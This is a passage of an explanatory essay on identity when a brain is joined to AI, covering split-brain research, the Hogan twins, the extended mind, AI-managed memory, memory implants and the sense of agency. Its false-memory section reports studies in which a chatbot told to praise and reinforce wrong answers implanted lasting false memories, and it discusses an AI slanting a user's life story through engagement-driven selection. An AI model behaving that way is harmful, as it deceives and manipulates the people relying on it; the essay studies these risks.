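2. He chose a related picture with each hand. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel.
3. The researchers asked him why he had chosen the shovel. His left hemisphere, which produced the answer, had no information about the snow.
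4. He replied that the claw went with the chicken and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed", according to Gazzaniga's caption on a Planetary Society page.

The patient gave a fluent, apparently sincere answer that was wrong, when he could have said that he didn't know. *Creative brains* reports that Gazzaniga explained such answers by a "left hemisphere interpreter", a system that fits incomplete information into a story that makes sense. So if Mara gave a good reason for a movement that her AI had selected, her answer would be weak evidence that the reason had produced the movement.

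### The dispute over one conscious patient or two

Trials like this persuaded many researchers that the operation leaves two conscious minds in one head. *Split brain* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) challenged this view with tests on two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. As expected, the patients could not compare pictures on opposite sides of their visual field. But wherever a picture appeared, they could report its presence, location, orientation and identity well above chance. They were equally accurate whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech, and this held even for answers they were confident of. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but does not create two conscious perceivers.

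In *Unifying control over the body* (2018), Volz, Hillyard and colleagues replied that two minds could produce the same results. Either hemisphere can guide either hand in simple pointing tasks, and connections deep in the brain, which the surgery leaves intact, may carry crude information about location. The hemispheres may also use cross-cueing, in which one produces a signal, such as a tiny eye movement, that the other can detect. One earlier patient, LB, could name digits from 2 to 9 that only his right hemisphere had seen, but he took longer for larger digits. He explained that he counted silently until a number "stood out".

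Reaction times can expose a trick like LB's, but Pinto's group had not reported them for the experiments with spoken answers. Volz and colleagues also disputed how much information had crossed between the hemispheres. They noted that in one experiment a patient answering through the "wrong" hemisphere could report where a picture was but not what it showed, as they would expect if the cues were crude.

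Newer results have not settled whether split-brain patients have unified control. At a symposium in March 2026, Michael Miller reported that some German patients who had recently had the surgery showed no sign of it when they did a version of Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), Edward de Haan, one of Pinto's co-authors, defended the original interpretation at the same meeting. The results may conflict because patients differ. *Visual integration across fixation* describes a patient, DDC, who was very poor at matching pictures across the two sides but confident that he was doing well. He could combine the information when the task forced him to work deliberately, one step at a time, which could be done by either one slow mind or two minds that had learned to cue each other.

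### How little connection is enough

Some patients keep part of the corpus callosum. A German patient known as BT was 22 when his surgeon stopped the operation early because an artery was becoming congested. This left about a centimetre of fibres at the back, in a region that researchers mainly associate with vision. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) expected BT to combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he felt with his two hands. They compared him with three patients whose corpus callosum was completely cut. In one test, a researcher touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same place on that hand or the other one.

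| Correct answers | BT | NR (complete cut) | TJ (complete cut) | LJ (complete cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a touch on the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Locating it on the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Naming an object in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Naming an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

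Guessing would have been right 20% or 25% of the time, depending on the test. BT did well throughout, while the other patients mostly failed when the task required one hemisphere to use information from the other. TJ said she felt nothing in her left hand, although she had located touches on it accurately. She also struggled to arrange coloured blocks with her right hand and blamed her eyesight, then completed most of the patterns quickly with her left.

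Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, studied brain activity in six patients. Four had a completely severed corpus callosum, BT had kept about 10% of his, and another patient had kept about 62%. According to Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, the team scanned the patients at rest to measure how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together, and compared the results with those of 100 healthy adults. Coordination between the hemispheres was drastically reduced after complete cuts but nearly normal in both patients with partial cuts.

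BT is only one person, and he completed few trials of each test. Bekir and colleagues first tested him almost six years after surgery, so they cannot tell whether his brain had worked this way all along or had rerouted its signals over time. Some earlier patients with similar remnants had specific problems within a few months of their operations. BT also kept a centimetre of tissue, which would contain around 20 million fibres if they were evenly spread, far more connections than any current brain implant provides.

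Synchronised activity also doesn't prove communication. After complete cuts, some networks for sensation and movement still looked connected on the scans even though the patients failed the behavioural tests. A later Cognitive Neuroscience Society abstract describes scanning eight patients while they watched a film, to test whether the same sights and sounds could make the hemispheres look connected without any direct exchange. Mara's doctors would face the same problem, since her brain and her AI might be synchronised only because both were responding to the same conversation.

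The neuroscientist Christof Koch thinks patients like BT support integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's integration. On this theory, cutting the fibres gradually weakens the whole brain's integration. At some point, cutting a few more makes the whole brain less integrated than a single hemisphere, and one mind abruptly becomes two. Koch places BT before that point and the patients with complete cuts after it. The evidence fits his prediction, but it comes from patients who had kept about 62%, 10% or none of the corpus callosum, so integration might still decline gradually between 10% and none. The tests also measured what patients could do, not how many minds they had.

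### Two minds, one mind or no whole number

People who think split-brain patients have two minds point to how much the right hemisphere can do alone. Volz and colleagues note that patients can match a picture shown on the left to a word, remember it and act on it appropriately without being able to say what it was. In one experiment, patients found a target about twice as fast when the display was divided between the two sides, while healthy people gained nothing from the division. This is good evidence that the hemispheres search independently, but weaker evidence of two conscious minds, because healthy brains also run many unconscious processes in parallel.

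Those who think a split-brain patient has one mind point out that, in ordinary life, patients say they feel unchanged and their families see one person. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers from both sides, compares one mind with divided perception to somebody watching a film whose sound and picture are out of step. But when a patient says she feels unchanged, her left hemisphere produces the words, so she might say the same thing even if there were a second mind in her right hemisphere.

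In 1971, the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that no whole number of minds fits these patients, because they are too divided in the laboratory to have one mind and too well coordinated elsewhere to have two. De Haan and colleagues illustrate his view with the idea of one and a half perspectives, but Nagel went further. He thought our ordinary idea of a single, countable mind might not apply to the patients at all.

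Another possibility is partial unity. Suppose a patient sees a dog on the left and a tree on the right while feeling anxious. She might experience the anxiety together with the dog and together with the tree, but never experience the dog and the tree together. This would explain why emotions seem more unified than vision in these patients. Critics object that nobody can imagine such an experience from the inside, but the same is true of having two separate streams of consciousness.

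The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter explored partial unity but did not adopt it in her 2018 book *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*. She argues there that a split-brain patient has two minds but is one person. Each hemisphere supports its own conscious thinking, but neither thinker distinguishes itself from the other. When either thinks "I", it thinks of the same human being, with one body and one life. The two thinkers rarely have good reason to think of each other as somebody else, whereas the two men in Parfit's imagined division soon do, because they have separate bodies. On Schechter's view, finding a second mind in Mara's head would not by itself show that a second person was there.

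In 2020, the joint review concluded that the evidence could not show whether consciousness in a split brain is divided. It proposed asking patients to choose freely among four options and to indicate the choice by imagining a particular activity, which a scanner could detect in each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres had independent minds, their choices should often differ. By March 2026, researchers had tried a related imagery test on 25 healthy people, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2026).

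### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Split-brain research studies what happens when the connection within one brain is weakened, whereas the Canadian twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in 2006, started life with two connected brains. They are joined at the head, and The New York Times' *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind* describes the thin line of tissue that their neurosurgeon called a "thalamic bridge". It links their thalami, the structures deep in each brain that relay most sensory information.

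Medical scans revealed the bridge, but the evidence about what the twins can do is weaker. Cochrane (2020), in *A case of shared consciousness*, found no thorough first-hand scientific report on their abilities and relied mainly on newspaper articles and television documentaries.

Informal demonstrations suggest that each twin receives some of the other's sensations. With her own eyes covered, Tatiana can report what Krista's eyes see, and Krista can report what one of Tatiana's eyes sees. Each can tell where somebody is touching the other. A documentary reported brain scans suggesting that both twins' brains handle signals from Krista's right arm and Tatiana's left leg, and that either twin can move those limbs. These are the closest things to tests, but nobody has published them as controlled experiments, and film-makers choose the most striking moments.

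Other claims come from the family. The Walrus' *How Conjoined Twins Are Making Scientists Question the Concept of Self* reports that when the twins were babies, their parents noticed that a pacifier in one girl's mouth stopped the other from crying. Their mother says that when one gets angry, the other automatically does too. In a frequently repeated story, Tatiana likes ketchup and Krista tries to stop her eating it. The twins say they talk to each other in their heads. Cochrane suggests an easy test of this, in which they silently agree on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud at the same moment.

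Almost everyone who knows the twins regards them as two people. They have different tastes, they sometimes fight, and one can sleep while the other is awake. Several philosophers have inferred that two people can share some experiences without becoming one. But the twins may have matching experiences rather than shared ones. If somebody strokes Krista's cheek, both girls may have a single sensation in common, or the bridge may carry signals that produce a second, matching sensation in Tatiana. Cochrane admits that no practical test or report could distinguish these possibilities. In principle, neuroscientists could try to alter the sensation itself for one twin and see whether it had to change for the other, but they cannot yet do this precisely enough.

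He nevertheless argues that the twins probably share some of their pain:

1. The brain has no central place where it collects everything and makes it conscious.
2. So each aspect of an experience is probably located where the brain processes that aspect, and the brain does not copy it elsewhere first.
3. When Tatiana feels an injury to Krista's arm, Krista's brain has already processed some aspects of the pain before the signal crosses the bridge.
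4. Those aspects are therefore a single experience that both girls have.

Most of the dispute concerns the second step. According to some theories, a sensation becomes conscious only through activity across much of the brain, or through later processing that the twins do not share. Cochrane replies that whatever makes a sensation conscious need not be in the same place as the sensation. That is possible, but someone who thinks an experience is partly made up of its connections to the rest of a person's mind could still say there are two pains. The twins' reports are mixed. Tatiana said a headache belonged to "both of us", but after Tatiana fell while sledging, Krista said she had felt the fall and it hadn't hurt her.

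In an interview published by Mind Matters (2025), Koch imagined engineers linking his brain to that of the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor with more and more fibres. Past some threshold, he said, "Mike will disappear. Christof will disappear," leaving one mind with four hemispheres. Egnor replied that the Hogan twins were a natural version of this experiment. The twins show that a link between brains need not merge two people, but they do not refute Koch, since their bridge may fall below his threshold. It may also matter that each twin's brain developed mainly with its own body, whereas BT's hemispheres had worked together for 22 years before his operation.

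### Joining a brain to an AI

The amount of data passing between Mara's brain and her AI would be weak evidence of whether they formed one mind. According to Neuroscience News' *Split Brain Does Not Lead to Split Consciousness*, Pinto estimated that separated hemispheres exchange perhaps one bit a second, or a single yes or no, and noted that this is less than people exchange in ordinary conversation. Since two people do not become one person by talking, something other than the amount of information exchanged must explain why Pinto's patients have one mind, if he is right that they do.

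Integration is a better candidate. Volz and colleagues describe a patient, JW, who saw "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other and drew a bow and arrow with his left hand, so he seemed to have combined the two ideas. But when he saw "hot" and "dog", he drew a fire with a dog on top, and never a hot dog. Both words had influenced the same hand without forming a single thought. Mara's doctors could run a similar test by giving half of a clue to her brain and the other half to her AI. If she understood the whole clue at once, that would suggest close integration. If she had to work through a series of prompts, as LB did with his numbers, the two systems might only be communicating well. Even immediate success would not prove there was one conscious mind, because a well-designed tool could also combine the clues and give her the answer.

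When Tatiana sees through Krista's eyes, each girl could be having the experience. If Mara's AI sent pictures from a camera to her brain, she might see them just as vividly, but she could share the experience with the AI only if it were conscious.

Two minds can share control of a limb without merging. If the documentary is right, both twins can move Krista's right arm, but they are still two people. Similarly, when Mara's AI helps steer her hand, that does not mean the AI has become part of her mind.

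The comparison with split brains has serious limits. The two hemispheres are made of the same kind of tissue, grew together, and share a body and a past. Engineers would have trained Mara's AI elsewhere, perhaps on other people's data, and it might serve thousands of users at once. BT's case offers some hope that a brain can make good use of a narrow link, but his brain may have had years to reorganise on both sides of it. An AI component would also have to adapt to Mara, and a software update could undo what it had learned.

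The greatest difference between a split brain and a brain joined to AI is that both hemispheres could plausibly have experiences, while an AI component may have none. Complex activity in the component would not show that it has experiences. Surgeons sometimes leave a hemisphere in the skull after cutting almost all its links to the body and the other hemisphere. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* reports that such a hemisphere keeps a pattern of coordinated activity also found in intact brains, but it is still unknown whether the hemisphere can support consciousness.

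Theories of consciousness could also disagree about whether Mara's hybrid is one conscious mind, even if her doctors knew everything about how the implant worked. If integrated information theory is correct, connecting her to an ordinary computer would probably not enlarge her conscious mind, however well the two worked together. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems, so an AI that took part in the broadcast might count as part of the same conscious system.

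## Memory that an AI stores and selects

Most of what a person remembers is not conscious at any given moment, so an AI might become part of Mara's memory even if it has no conscious experience. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known argument that memory can lie outside the head. Its example is Otto, an imagined man with Alzheimer's disease who writes new information in a notebook he carries everywhere.

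### Otto's notebook

In a thought experiment by Clark and Chalmers, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto hears about it too, looks up the address in his notebook and walks there. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry serves the same purpose for him as Inga's memory does for her.

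Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative view that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook. They argue that it adds a needless step to every explanation of what he does, as if we explained Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. If Otto had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have walked there, even with exactly the same brain. They conclude that two people with identical brains can have different beliefs.

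Four features make the notebook a good candidate for part of Otto's mind:

1. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure about the fourth condition, since people might also acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They asked whether Otto would believe something another person had slipped into his notebook, but did not answer.

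The philosopher Brie Gertler calls the claim that beliefs can lie outside the brain the more contentious part of their case. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, the claim's best-known critics, object that causing a thought is different from being part of one. The metal strip in a thermostat bends because the room warms up, but the bending happens only in the strip. Similarly, the notebook might cause Otto's belief about the museum without containing it. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, supporters of "embedded" cognition take this position. They accept that people think with the help of their surroundings but deny that the surroundings are part of the mind.

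The thermostat example is a good answer to the argument that the notebook is part of Otto's mind merely because it affects him. But Clark and Chalmers rely on the stronger claim that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga. Their critics dispute this too, partly because ink marks mean something only if people agree on how to read them, while brain states seem to need no such agreement.

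Someone who rewrote Otto's notebook would send him to the wrong street, whether or not the notebook is part of his mind. But whether it is part of his mind affects what kind of wrong this would be. If the notebook is only a tool, the person has damaged his property and deceived him. Clark and Chalmers suggest that if the mind extends into such objects, interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

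### From a notebook to an AI

Unlike Otto's notebook, which does nothing while it is closed, Mara's AI chooses what to save, condenses a week of conversation into a paragraph, and brings up memories she didn't ask for. It has the first two features because it is always with her and answers at once, and it has the third if she accepts its answers without checking.

Memory that an AI writes often lacks the fourth feature, past acceptance. Mara, for example, has never seen the paragraph that the AI wrote overnight. If she can believe only what she has accepted, she doesn't believe the paragraph until she reads it and agrees with it. If past acceptance is unnecessary, she might believe whatever the AI writes as soon as it saves the file, including its mistakes. That is hard to accept, because she would then believe things that had never crossed anyone's mind.

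*ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes Digital Andy, a language model that answers questions with the help of 58 of Clark's publications. An app converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and gives them to the model. The paper concludes that these passages are probably not part of the model's extended memory in the way that Otto's notebook is part of his, because Otto opens his notebook himself, whereas the model passively receives the results of the app's search. This is the lead author's view, and the three authors do not all agree on how much this difference matters.

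They also imagine an assistant, George, who looks things up for Otto. George might still belong to Otto's extended memory if he responds to Otto's requests or anticipates what Otto needs. By that test, Mara's AI has a good claim to being part of her memory when she asks it for her brother's medication history, but a much weaker one when it shows her an old holiday photo because its maker wants her to keep using the app.

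In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) propose "midtended" cognition, a category between creation that a person steers from within and processes that extend into outside tools. The term would fit a diary entry that Mara began and the AI finished, since the entry is not simply her own thought or a record of one.

In *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, Zhao (2026) argues that an AI becomes part of a person's thinking, rather than just a model of it, when three conditions are met. The AI and the person must have been adapting to each other for at least six months. The AI must do the mental task about as well as the person did, including in new situations. Its output must also affect what the person does, which must in turn affect the AI. Otto's notebook would fail because it never adapts to him, but Mara's AI could meet all three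 conditions even if she had never approved anything it wrote.

Zhao proposes to measure mutual adaptation partly by mutual information, or how much one can learn about the state of one system from the state of the other. This measure is symmetrical, so it could be just as high if Mara had adopted the AI's version of her life as if the AI had learned hers. Zhao also requires evidence that each has adapted to the other, but an AI could meet that requirement by learning Mara's habits very well while teaching her a slanted version of her past.

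Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) are more worried about this in *AI as Part of Self*. They agree that AI can become part of the self, but they warn against letting it take over judging what is true. One ability they want to protect is source monitoring, which means keeping track of where information came from. Mara would need to know whether she remembered an argument with her brother herself, the AI had recorded it, or the AI had inferred it from two angry emails.

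People already find it difficult to remember which work was their own and which involved AI. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people worked on ideas and texts with and without AI. When asked later which they had produced on their own, they got some wrong. Inexperience is unlikely to be the main reason, since 139 of them used AI tools at least several times a week.

Mara could therefore keep one kind of psychological link to her earlier self while the other weakens. In *Surviving Cognitive Hybridization*, Facal suggests that reliable retrieval by an AI could preserve the continuity of someone's memory, even if absorbing the AI's beliefs without reflection weakened their connectedness. He thinks that what must persist is a stable structure of beliefs, reasons and intentions that the person endorses. Mara might be able to look up any day of her life and still hold a view of that life that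 she had never thought through.

### Living by a story

The philosopher Marya Schechtman argued in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) that people make themselves who they are by understanding their lives as stories. She was asking which actions, experiences and traits are truly a person's own, rather than whether someone is the same individual as before. Her answer was those that have a place in the person's narrative. A person doesn't have to write an autobiography, only to see their present as growing out of their past and leading to a future. For example, a woman might turn down a job abroad because she is the sort of sister who stays.

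Schechtman set two conditions for such stories. The person must be able to explain parts of the story when asked, and the story must fit the basic facts. Believing that he commanded the French army at Waterloo does not make a man Napoleon. An AI that showed Mara only true records could help her meet both conditions. But if it also decided which facts she saw, her story could fit them all and still be badly misleading.

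Galen Strawson rejected this approach in his essay "Against Narrativity" (2004). He denied both that everyone experiences life as a story and that everyone ought to. He described himself as "Episodic", meaning that he has little sense that his present self existed in the distant past or will exist in the distant future. He knows he is the same human being he was as a child, but he doesn't treat his childhood as an earlier part of a story. He also thought that people who keep retelling their lives tend to move further from the truth about themselves.

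If Mara is Episodic, a slanted life story might do little harm to her sense of who she is, but it could still mislead her about practical matters, such as what she promised her brother or whether he enjoyed her visits. Strawson's objection therefore limits how much an AI's selection of memories can affect identity, but the selection still needs care.

### Changing a story without a false statement

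An AI that manages a person's memories records, stores and ranks events, then retrieves, summarises and retells some of them. Each step can alter the story even if everything the AI writes is true.

| Step | How it could change Mara's story |
|---|---|
| Record | Mara turns off the microphone at her brother's home to protect his privacy, so the AI records her job in detail and her care for him hardly at all. |
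| Store | The AI keeps emails permanently but deletes video after a year. Written quarrels outlast pleasant afternoons. |
| Rank | The AI puts events that brought many congratulations above events that nobody else noticed. |
| Retrieve | Mara asks when she helped her brother. The search misses the night she sat up with him, because she mentioned it in the middle of a long entry about work. |
| Summarise | The AI writes "She moved away and saw him once a month." It could have written "She travelled back every month to see him." |
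| Retell | The AI now works from its summary, not from the original records. "She visited every month except when she was ill" becomes "She missed some visits." |

Smart and colleagues encountered the retrieval problem in a real system when they asked Digital Andy about Clark's cat, Lolo. The app found the cat when it searched Clark's work paragraph by paragraph. But it found no mention of Lolo when it searched the same publications in longer sections, and the model failed to recognise that Clark had a cat. A single list of numbers representing a long section tends to lose small details, so the way the text was divided determined what the system could recall.

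Ranking can have an even larger effect. Suppose Mara's AI has recorded 1,000 events and shows her 20 of them every birthday. It scores each event from 0 to 10 for how much she cared for somebody and for how much she achieved at work. Twenty events, such as a night beside her brother's hospital bed, score 9 for care and 2 for achievement. Another twenty, such as her promotion, score 2 for care and 9 for achievement. The other 960 score no more than 5 for either. The AI gives care a weight *w*, ranks the events by *w* × care + (1 − *w*) × achievement, and shows her the top 20.

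| Weight on care | Score of the 20 caring events | Score of the 20 career events | What Mara sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 5.57 | 5.43 | Only the caring events: a life of loyalty |
| 49% | 5.43 | 5.57 | Only the career events: a life of ambition |

A change of two percentage points replaces all 20 events with others that also really happened. The two groups have nearly the same scores, but the AI selects only 20 events, so it leaves out the whole group that scores slightly lower.

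No way of choosing 20 events out of 1,000 is neutral, including choosing at random. On average, a random 20 would contain about 19 ordinary events and less than one from each of the other groups. Mara would get an accurate idea of how she spends her time, mostly on shopping and bus journeys, but would learn little about what mattered to her.

Mara's own memory is selective too, and it may flatter her. But what she remembers unaided depends partly on what she cares about, while an engineer who has never met her might set *w* to whatever keeps users looking at the screen. She could notice the slant if she still remembered the events the AI left out, but she might have forgotten them after years of relying on it to remember for her.

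### False memories

Everything in Mara's birthday collection is true. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere have tested what happens when an AI gives people false details.

In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 pictures, including news photographs and personal snapshots. After two minutes of Pac-Man, each participant saw a second set labelled "AI-enhanced image". For some groups, an AI had altered half the pictures, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a bride's expression. For others, it had turned the pictures into five-second videos. Participants then answered questions about the originals. The table shows what share of the answers about the 12 key pictures were false memories.

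| What participants saw the second time | False memories |
|---|---|
| The original pictures again | 18.9% |
| AI videos of the original pictures | 23.7% |
| AI-edited pictures | 31.4% |
| AI videos of the edited pictures | 38.7% |

People who saw videos of edited pictures made about twice as many errors as those who saw the originals again, and were about 19% more confident in those errors. The label did not prevent the errors, and the experiment could not test whether it reduced them because every group saw it. Participants answered within minutes, about pictures of other people's lives. Mara would be harder to fool about her own wedding, at least while she remembered it well.

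In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Three groups then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question was about a camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The first group filled in a form, and the second answered a chatbot with a fixed script. The third talked to a generative chatbot that the researchers had told to agree with people's answers and reinforce them, so it praised wrong answers and added details. A control group had no interview. All four groups took a memory test straight afterwards and another a week later.

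| Group | False memories at once | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are averages over the five misleading details. The generative chatbot's effect lasted, but the gap between its group and the control group shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16, because the control group, who had talked to nobody, also remembered more things that never happened. The chatbot was designed to mislead, so we can't infer from this result how often an ordinary assistant would mislead people. An AI that merely agreed too readily could still have a similar effect if Mara guessed wrongly about her past and it praised her memory.

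Misleading conversation may distort memory more than misleading text does. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article, and most then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. Those who talked to a chatbot that slipped in false details had the most false memories. The misleading summary had a smaller effect, which *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports was not statistically significant. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot were also the least confident in what they recalled.

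In all three experiments, the AI presented false material. None measured how years of true but selected records would affect a person's view of their own life. That effect is the greater risk for Mara if her AI never lies.

### Memory implants

An implant could also act on memory inside the brain. Current experiments focus on the hippocampus, a structure that helps turn experiences into memories. Signals pass from its CA3 region to its CA1 region. A computer model learns from a patient's recordings how CA3 activity predicts CA1 activity, and electrodes then deliver a matching pattern of pulses. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* reports that the first human trial, in eight patients, improved scores on a picture-matching task by about 35%. It adds that nobody has established how general the effect is, and that constant high-frequency stimulation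 often makes memory worse.

In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen memories of particular kinds of things. Their 14 volunteers had epilepsy and already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could locate their seizures. The researchers recorded each patient's hippocampus during a task with pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles, and worked out a separate stimulation pattern for each category. In a later session, they stimulated the hippocampus with the matching pattern for four seconds as a new picture appeared, then tested whether the patient recognised it.

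Stimulation significantly changed performance in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, with improvements outnumbering declines by almost two to one. In patients with impaired memory who were stimulated on both sides of the brain, performance changed in 37.9% of combinations, and improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one. Nearly all the benefit was in this group, so the results are encouraging for treatment but give little support for improving a healthy memory. Roeder and colleagues admit that their patterns were not very accurate.

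These implants help people form new memories, but they do not bring back old ones or hold a copy of anybody's past. *Decoding Naturalistic Episodic Memory with Artificial Intelligence and Brain‐Machine Interface* says it is still unclear whether artificial patterns of activity could recreate the richness of a real event. It also describes an experiment in which researchers tagged the neurons that were active while rodents explored one place, then created a fear memory by reactivating those neurons during something unpleasant. The human trials have done nothing similar, and *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls the whole approach "still largely exploratory".

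Roeder and colleagues hope that future implants could strengthen especially important memories, such as a child's name or whether the stove is on. This would raise the selection problem again, because somebody would have to decide which memories were important. When Mara's present AI ranks its records badly, they stay in place and she can search them again. But if an implant failed to strengthen an experience as it happened, there might be no record of it to search later.

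### Benefits and safeguards

Without an outside memory, someone like Otto may not remember a matter at all. An AI could tell him who was at the door, what he had talked about with his daughter yesterday, and why he had decided to sell the house. It could also help him carry out plans he had made and then forgotten. Psychological connectedness includes such intentions, so he would keep links to his earlier self that he would otherwise lose. Relatives seem to care more about moral character than memory when they judge whether a patient is still the same person, but the AI might still make Otto himself feel much less lost.

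Records can also protect people from ordinary forgetting. In the robbery experiment, false memories nearly doubled in a week in the control group, which did not use AI. Participants could have corrected them by watching the video again.

Some people might even reasonably want an altered record of their past. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that AI could help people cope with trauma by making a gloomy day look sunny in a photograph, but they suspect that people would eventually forget they had edited the picture. Mara should therefore be able to recover the original.

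The most basic safeguard is to keep untouched originals so that any later distortion can be corrected, but this is not enough by itself. Participants in the picture experiment misremembered the originals even though they had seen them minutes earlier, and few people would search through 1,000 events to check a collection of 20. The AI could make checking easier by linking each sentence of a summary to the records behind it and marking the parts it inferred. Gutoreva and colleagues similarly want AI systems to give justifications, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources.

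Mara should also be able to see the selection rule in a form she can use. The AI could show her the loyal and the ambitious collections side by side and tell her that 960 other events are in neither. This would help her more than "Care: 49%", which would mean very little to her. When she tries to recall something, the AI could ask open questions and wait for her answer before showing her a record. It should not praise an answer that it cannot confirm.

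All of this works best for people who still remember enough to notice mistakes. Someone with advanced dementia may depend on the AI most and be least able to check it. A relative could check it instead, but relatives have their own versions of the past. Mara's brother, for example, might prefer the collection that makes her look loyal. Mara could reduce this risk by choosing the rules herself while her memory is still good enough to judge the results.

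## The feeling of authorship when a machine shares control of an action

Mara can check what her AI tells her about last year against the original records, but when her implant helps move her arm, she has only her feeling of having moved it to go on. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency, the experience of causing and controlling an action. Experiments with a paralysed man show how much it can differ from actual control.

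### How the feeling arises

The best-known explanation is the comparator model, which Dutta (2025) reviews in *Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Sense of Agency*. It has four steps:

1. When the brain commands a movement, it keeps a copy of the command.
2. It uses the copy to predict how the movement will look and feel.
3. It compares this prediction with what the senses report.
4. If they match, the person feels "I did that". If the result comes late or in the wrong place, the feeling weakens or disappears.

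The model also explains why people can't tickle themselves. The brain predicts the touch and dampens the sensation. If a robot arm passes on someone's own stroke after an unexpected delay, the touch tickles more and seems less like their own doing.

Dutta separates the feeling of agency, which comes without reflection, from the judgement of agency, which comes from thinking about what happened. In the psychologist Chris Frith's version of the model, the feeling depends on whether sensations match the prediction, while the judgement depends on whether the result matches the goal. Suppose Mara reaches for a cup and her implant makes the movement smoother than she expected. The movement might feel slightly odd, but she could still conclude that she picked up the cup.

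Neither comparison depends on who produced the movement. If a machine delivers exactly the movement Mara predicted, neither will show a mismatch. She should therefore find the machine's help harder to notice as it gets better at helping her.

### Intentional binding

People asked whether they caused something may reason their way to an answer, so psychologists looked for a less direct measure. In a typical experiment, someone presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and either estimates the delay or uses a fast clock to report when the events happened. After a voluntary press, the press and the tone seem closer together in time than they were. Many researchers have used this effect, called intentional binding, as a sign of the sense of agency.

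Intentional binding, the tendency to perceive an action and its result as closer together in time, may have little to do with intention. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes an experiment in which people showed the same binding while passively watching a virtual copy of their own arm press the key. In other studies, binding grew with the probability that the first event had caused the second. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) adds that binding often fails to correlate with what people say about their own control. A short estimate of the interval may therefore show only that a person's brain has linked the two events as cause and effect.

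### A man whose implant moved his own hand

Researchers can't easily separate the command to move a hand from the movement itself in a healthy person, but they could in a man whose neck injury had paralysed his hands. He had 96 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls the right hand. Software worked out which of four hand movements he was attempting, and electrical stimulation of his forearm muscles then produced it. By stimulating the opposite movement instead, researchers could make his hand close when he had tried to open it.

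In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) ran more than 840 trials with a man using such an interface and asked after each one whether he had been in control of the movement. In one experiment, he saw a virtual hand laid over his hidden real one. He said yes in 93.8% of trials when the virtual hand made the movement he intended and 5.2% when it made the opposite one. In another, he had to rely on what he felt in his arm, and the corresponding figures were 97.5% and 8.8%. A third experiment, of 448 trials, combined what he saw with what he felt.

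| His real hand | The virtual hand he saw | "Yes, it was me" | Average confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed | Obeyed | 100% | 84 |
| Obeyed | Did the opposite | 68.9% | 59 |
| Did the opposite | Obeyed | 52.2% | 55 |
| Did the opposite | Did the opposite | 7.6% | 72 |

He denied authorship of about 31% of the movements in which his real hand did what he had commanded but the virtual hand did not. When the virtual hand did what he had commanded and his real hand did the opposite, he claimed authorship more than half the time.

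These figures give a rough idea of how reliable his answer was. Suppose the real hand obeys in half of all trials. If sight and touch always agree, a "yes" makes it 93% likely that the hand obeyed. If they always conflict, the likelihood is only 57%, little better than a coin toss.

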